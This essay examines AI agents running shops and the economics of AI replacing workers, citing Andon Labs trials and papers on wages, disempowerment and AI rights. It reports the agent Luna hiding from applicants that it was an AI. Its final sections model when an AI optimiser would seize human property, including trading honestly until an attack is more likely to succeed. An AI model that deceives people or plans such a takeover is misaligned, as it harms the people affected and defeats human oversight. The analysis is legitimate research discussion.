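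For the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour, as chief executive. Seymour told Claudius to seek approval for every financial decision and to sell nothing at a margin below 50 per cent. According to Anthropic, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. Seymour had been told to be strict and refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, and the number of refunds tripled. The businesses improved, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though Anthropic had also given the agents a better model and better tools for tracking stock and customers.

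Similar softness ruined a trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where two agents with $1,000 between them bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Customers there could ask the agents for particular products over the office chat system, though not every request succeeded. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested a later agent, Vendo, in 2026, it refused to get them edible insects, firearms or marijuana (Fortune, 2026).

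The agents were generous in the shops and mean in the simulation, but the two settings differ in several ways, so the reason is hard to identify. The shops had real customers, who were often colleagues of the people running the trial and were trying to get a bargain. The early shops also used older models. Opus 4.6 and its successors had more training in pursuing goals over long tasks, and Claude World quotes Andon Labs's concern that such training may be changing how models behave. If that is the reason, newer models would be less generous than the early shopkeepers.

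### Working for Luna

Nearly all these tests involve customers, but very few involve human workers. The main exception is Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone.

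Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It reasoned that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse people and probably put off good applicants before they had read about the role.

That is a small but clear case of an employer getting round the participation constraint. Luna expected some applicants to dislike working for an AI. It could have met that preference by paying more or hiring only people who did not mind, but keeping quiet was cheaper. The applicants could still leave once they found out, but by then they might have turned down another job.

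Andon Labs protected the workers by setting some of the terms of employment itself, rather than leaving them all to Luna. It formally employs everyone who works in the shop, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The shop therefore can't show what wage an AI would offer if it were free to choose, or whether it would cut pay when workers had few alternatives.

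Luna was lax about discipline. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had cameras to catch bad work and had written an attendance policy, but it lost track of the policy. For months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. In August 2026, people at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, which they reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

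Luna also neglected its customers by accident. Two doctors who visited in June could not buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the human assistant to take payment. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails and trying payment links that failed, and the mugs they eventually received were broken. Luna had a commercial reason to serve them. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The shop has not made a profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one.

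Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. Distill Intelligence reports that the café made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, a little over $4,000, and that Mona accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity. We can't tell from sales alone whether the café covers its costs. Petersson told Fortune that the agents do best with simple operations such as vending machines, and that the café and the shop are harder because they involve baristas, contractors and city regulators.

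Luna's patience with the late employee is weak evidence that an AI manager would be kind to staff. Luna may have been patient partly because it was trained to be gentle, since a harsher agent might have dismissed the employee at the second or third warning. But much of the patience came from forgetting, and Luna recommended dismissal as soon as somebody reminded it of the policy. A manager with the same instructions and a better memory would probably have recommended it months earlier.

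## When the optimiser stops needing people

The bakery's owner attended to his assistant's comfort because he needed an hour of her work and could not force her to do it. But a machine might take over her job, so that he would lose nothing if she refused, or he might gain the power to punish her for refusing.

### What a worker can earn beside a machine

Suppose a machine can do the assistant's work for 12 an hour. However well the bread sells, the owner will now spend at most 12 an hour on her wage and comfort combined. His best offer is a wage of 8 with 4 spent on comfort, which makes the job worth 16 to her. If her outside option is still worth 30, she will turn him down and he will use the machine. Because he no longer needs her labour, he has no participation constraint to satisfy and can neglect her preferences without losing any profit. If other employers use the machines too, her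 outside option will fall, and she may have to accept the job worth 16.

People who expect wages to hold up anyway often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose a machine can bake 100 loaves or draw 100 maps in an hour, while a person can bake 4 loaves or draw one map. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time each takes to draw a map, the person could bake 4 loaves and the machine only one, so she does best to bake bread and trade it for maps. If she swaps 4 loaves for 2 maps, she gets twice as many maps as she could have drawn in the hour. The machine's owner gains too, because the machine can draw 4 maps in the time it would take to bake those loaves.

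The same figures also limit her pay. The owner would never give more than 4 maps for her 4 loaves, so an hour of her work is worth at most 4 per cent of an hour of machine time. She can earn up to 4 an hour when machine time costs 100 an hour, but only up to 1 when it costs 25. If her food and rent come to 3 for each hour she works, she can live on the higher wage but not the lower one, even though both sides gain from trading at either price. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do useful work in 1960, but that work was usually worth less than the hay they ate.

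Comparative advantage implies only that a worker will do better by trading than by working alone with what she has. To feed herself alone she would need land, and owners of machines that get more out of the same land can outbid her for it. This is the central argument of Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations shared a fixed amount of farmland and wages stayed near subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. If machines can replace people, that floor disappears, and pay can fall to whatever it costs to run a machine. The essay's guess is a one in three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century. In its forecast, faster innovation holds wages up for some time first.

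### An economy that would not miss its workers

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the ceiling on pay to a whole economy. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and assumes that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, so growth requires ever more of it or an ever higher price for it. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it.

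One might expect AI to specialise in some of the bottleneck work and leave the rest to people, as the machine left the baking to a person. Restrepo shows why this would not last. The AI's part would keep growing while the people's part stayed the same size and held everything else back, so owners would gain by moving computing power into it. Eventually AI does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. A worker is then worth the computing power she saves:

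*wage ≤ output from one unit of computing power × units needed to do her work*

The ceiling on wages also applies to supplementary jobs, because employers would automate those too if pay rose above it. Restrepo suggests only that most human work may be too unimportant to automate, though Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction. Leaving that work to people would not make wages grow.

As a result, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Suppose copying all human work would take 8 units of computing power and the economy's computers supply 2. Workers can then receive at most 80 per cent of all income. If the computers supply 792 units instead, that maximum falls to 1 per cent, which can happen without anyone's pay falling.

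More surprisingly, Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before any automation by AI. Workers could always set up a district without AGI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much in total. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, workers must outbid AI companies for the district's site. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but a worker would benefit from that only if she owned some land.

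Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure than Restrepo that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no AI, but workers today would be moving from partial automation to full automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop paying workers the value their work adds. But Thompson and colleagues expect the transition to be slow, citing an estimate that even if the cost of computer vision halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades in work it could already do.

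Some jobs may continue to need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if physical tasks still need human workers, labour keeps a positive share of income however much computing power grows. This result depends on changing Restrepo's premise, so it helps workers only while robots cannot do those tasks at a reasonable cost. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose work has value because a human does it.

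Buyers may care less about the human touch elsewhere. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,025 people in which people and an AI designed simple computer games, and an AI coding agent wrote all the programs. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play those designed by people. Professional designers also did worse than the AI. Across the studies, buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two amounts could easily be chance. People who play a game for a minute may not care who made it and still want a human nurse, so the result is mainly evidence about cheap products whose makers the buyer never meets.

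Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, whereas in the AGI economy output would barely change. Even well-paid workers would then gain no bargaining power by striking, because their absence could reduce output by at most labour's tiny share of it.

### When customers have no wages

Firms might replace most of their workers with machines even though people would then have less to spend on what the firms sell. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm 30, but she then spends 40 less on the industry's products. If ten equal firms share that loss, each loses 4, so the firm that replaced her gains 26 while the industry loses 10. Each firm does best by replacing its workers whatever the others do, so all of them can end up with lower profits even if they all foresee it.

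A monopolist would keep her, because it would bear the whole loss of 40. Competition raised the bakery assistant's pay when two owners needed her, but here it makes her position worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation equal to the sales that other firms lose, which is 36 in this example. A basic income would raise living standards but would not make replacing the next worker any less profitable. In the simplest version of their model, owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. The loss is smaller if owners spend some of it there, or if the worker soon finds another job.

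Even the monopolist keeps a customer only because it wants revenue. A paperclip maximiser wants money only for what it can buy. As long as it needs other people's wire and labour, selling a box of paperclips for 40 helps it make another. Once it owns the mines, power stations and machines it needs, the 40 is useful only if someone still sells an input that lets it make paperclips more cheaply than it could alone. Otherwise, selling a box only leaves it with one fewer, so customers can't influence it however much money they offer.

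An agent told to maximise its bank balance would keep that goal, but it might find ways to raise the number without customers. Scott Alexander imagined an example in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), where AI-run companies might take over the stock market, set every share price to infinity and then cease all activity for good.

### Firms that sell only to firms

Alexander's essay begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. To raise profits, it replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys its shares. Eventually the company stops selling to families with cars and makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but none of its products go to people.

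Two companies would be enough for a closed loop of this kind. Suppose a mining robot digs 10 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building a robot takes 5 tonnes. One company mines the steel and the other builds the robots, so each robot supplies enough steel for two more. After ten generations, one robot has become 1,024 without either company needing a human customer.

Alexander also gave the main argument against this. The earliest companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every chain of sales ought to end with a person who wants something. Shares should likewise ultimately belong to people, even when companies own other companies. A loop of companies that serves nobody could form only by accident or because someone with money wanted it. He worried, though, that in a chain of a hundred companies, each might serve the next slightly badly, and the last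 might do almost nothing for people.

His argument works less well if the optimiser owns property itself. Alexander considered a charity with a fixed goal of supporting mathematical research and thought it would matter only in proportion to its wealth. But a patient agent that reinvests its income can accumulate more wealth than people who spend theirs. Human ownership isn't a complete safeguard either. In Ely and Szentes's model, people own all the firms, yet machines that copy themselves leave nothing for people to consume.

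If people do keep the capital, they can still buy things without working, and firms still have a reason to please them. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes an economy with no human labour or management whose objective is

*Σ pᵢxᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the amount of product *i* that reaches consumers and *pᵢ* is the price at which they will buy exactly that amount. Products that firms only use to make other products, such as engines that go into cars, count for nothing in themselves. They have "shadow prices" that reflect what they contribute to the things people buy. McAllester uses a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show that a plan satisfies the basic condition for maximising this objective when every process in use breaks even at these prices and no unused process would make a profit. A central planner and a set of profit-seeking firms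 can therefore arrive at the same plan.

The steel and robot companies would add nothing to this objective. If they used land or electricity that could have helped make something people buy, they would run at a loss. McAllester says that purchases act as votes in such an economy, but richer people have more votes, as in any market. McAllester suggests that prices would reflect people's values better if everyone received the same basic income.

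The condition identifies a good plan but can't keep the economy working towards one. McAllester suggests that an automated system pursuing this objective might go wrong as the economy changes. Somebody must also make sure that the votes are people's own. Hadfield and Koh point out that people may leave their shopping to AI agents, and if many of those agents make the same mistake, prices will stop reflecting what people want. The largest gap concerns income, because people without jobs would live on dividends or public payments, which they would keep receiving only as long as governments enforced their claims.

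### Governments that don't need their citizens

Governments may also come to need people less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has given even autocrats a reason to build schools and avoid provoking the public. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either.

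This can happen without any AI system plotting against people. A company that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't. The winners can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes human jobs harder to protect. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one in which AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

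Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals can harm a country by giving its rulers an income that doesn't depend on its people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to invest less in people for the same reason. They propose spreading AI tools that make ordinary people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions while people still have economic power.

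*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that the loss of wages would not disempower everybody, because human owners of capital would receive the income instead and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. Political leaders and heads of AI companies would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The post expects power to end up with a small group of people. It guesses that, if AI systems did what their developers intended, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. A small group of owners could still neglect most people's preferences as easily as a machine could.

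In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, each change makes the next one worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this leaves out resistance. People who feel threatened organise, he argues, and even the expectation of very advanced AI could cause social conflict that changes how it develops. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes change will go unopposed. But what workers can achieve by organising depends on what they can withhold, so they have most power before machines can replace them, when the danger is least obvious.

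### Have oil states neglected their citizens?

Oil-rich countries are a partial test, because a government funded by oil needs its citizens' work and taxes less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not just in the Middle East. He found some support for several explanations, including that oil money let governments reduce demand for representation by keeping taxes low and handing out benefits, and that it let them spend more on security forces.

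However, countries that rely on oil may differ from others in other ways. For example, a weak state may have kept a country from both developing other industries and becoming democratic. To account for such differences, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some evidence of the opposite.

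Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period studied hid a change. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of it in the 1970s, and oil made a move to democracy less likely only after that. If that is right, the effect of a windfall depends on who receives it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

The treatment of workers in the Gulf states fits the analogy badly. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait do little of the work but get free schooling, health care and well-paid public jobs, while the foreigners who do most of the work have had far fewer rights. Political standing can therefore protect people who have no economic power. But the rulers of these states still rely on human police and soldiers, and a government with automated forces would not.

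### Forcing people to work

The other way to escape dependence on workers is to take away their power to refuse. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky studied this in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, an employer can spend money on force, which makes refusing the job worse for a worker. The employer then pays her if the work succeeds and can punish her if it fails.

Suppose a threat makes refusing a job worse for a worker by the equivalent of 10 in pay. The employer can then promise her 10 less for success and make the punishment for failure worse by the same amount, and she still has as much reason to work hard. Because he pays only when the work succeeds, the cut saves him an average of 4 if the work succeeds 40 per cent of the time and 6 if it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Force therefore saves him more money when the worker puts in more effort. If her outside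 option gets worse, effort costs him less, so he demands more of it, and using more force becomes profitable too. Workers with the poorest alternatives suffer the most coercion for the same reason that a sole employer can pay them least.

A labour shortage can increase or reduce coercion. After the Black Death, serfdom declined in much of western Europe, but landlords in eastern Europe later tightened it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a shortage makes coercion more profitable by raising the price of what workers produce, but it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases only if the price effect is larger.

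Until 1875, British law allowed courts to punish workers for breaking a contract. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in 2013 that prosecutions rose when demand for textiles, iron and coal increased. They also found that after the law changed, wages rose more in counties that had prosecuted more workers. Employers who badly needed labour had used the courts to keep workers instead of paying them more.

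Machines eventually remove the motive for forced labour, since nobody would pay to guard and feed a worker whose job a machine does for less. The danger is greater before that point. In the model, an employer who still needs a worker is more inclined to use force if automation has destroyed most of her alternatives.

### Trade or seizure

An optimiser can use force to take property as well as labour. Suppose peaceful trade with people would be worth 100 to it in total. Trying to seize what they own would gain it 150 if it worked and cost it 50 if it failed. If the chance of success is *p*, seizure is worth 150*p* − 50(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than 100 when *p* is above 75 per cent. More generally, an optimiser that cares only about the average result will choose seizure when its chance of success is above

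*(value of trade + loss from failure) ÷ (gain from success + loss from failure)*

Changing one number at a time shows what keeps the peace:

| Situation | Value of trade | Gain if seizure works | Loss if it fails | Seizure pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Failure costs much more | 100 | 150 | 250 | 87.5% |
| Machines do most of what people did | 20 | 150 | 50 | 35% |
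| The optimiser can't keep what it earns | 0 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| It could use vastly more resources | 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 1.5% |

The third row links this choice to replacement, because the less the optimiser needs people, the less it gives up by attacking them. Its earlier conduct may give no warning of an attack. For example, if an attack had a 50 per cent chance of success today and would have a 90 per cent chance in ten years, the optimiser would do best to trade honestly until then.

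Gans (2018) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that a paperclip maximiser might nevertheless decide not to become powerful enough to seize anything. He assumes that stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones have, and that an AI can gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maximiser and would want something else, so it would take the maximiser's resources along with everyone else's. The maximiser would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off, so it would have to trade for its wire.

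The argument depends on the maximiser being unable to improve itself while keeping its goal, and Gans says the danger returns if it can. The maximiser might also give the specialist the goal of supplying it with resources. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure it had supplied enough and might keep gathering power to make certain. But a maximiser that counts only the average number of paperclips might take the risk. If trade would guarantee it a million paperclips, and a specialist had a one in a thousand chance of delivering a trillion, switching on the specialist would bring it a billion on average.

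Gans also concludes that an AI limited to voluntary trade can't make people worse off. This is true in the model, where people live on resources they own. In an economy with wages, the AI could make people worse off without taking anything by force, by doing their jobs for less and bidding up the price of land.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would each have reason to attack first, even though both would lose from a fight. An AI system has little to gain from peace if its owner can take everything it earns or switch it off, as in the fourth row of the table. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to make trade more attractive by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Many small trades would then give both sides something to lose. Their reason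 for proposing these rights is human safety, not the welfare of AI systems, and they think a bare right not to suffer needless harm would have little effect.

In the example, rights of this kind raise the minimum chance of success that makes seizure worthwhile from 25 to 75 per cent. They have this effect only while people have something worth buying, and only if the AI system believes that people will respect its rights later. They also matter little to an optimiser like the one in the last row, which could turn everything people own into paperclips and would attempt seizure even with a very small chance of success.

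Property could also make an attack more likely to succeed, because an AI system could spend its earnings on machines, allies or weapons. Gans suggests that keeping AI systems from owning property may help limit the harm they can do, which is the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein propose. Suppose a system without rights would try to seize what it wants if its chance of success were at least 25 per cent, but its chance is only 20 per cent. If rights made trade worth 100 but the system's new wealth raised its chance to 80 per cent, it would attack, although it would have kept the peace without rights.
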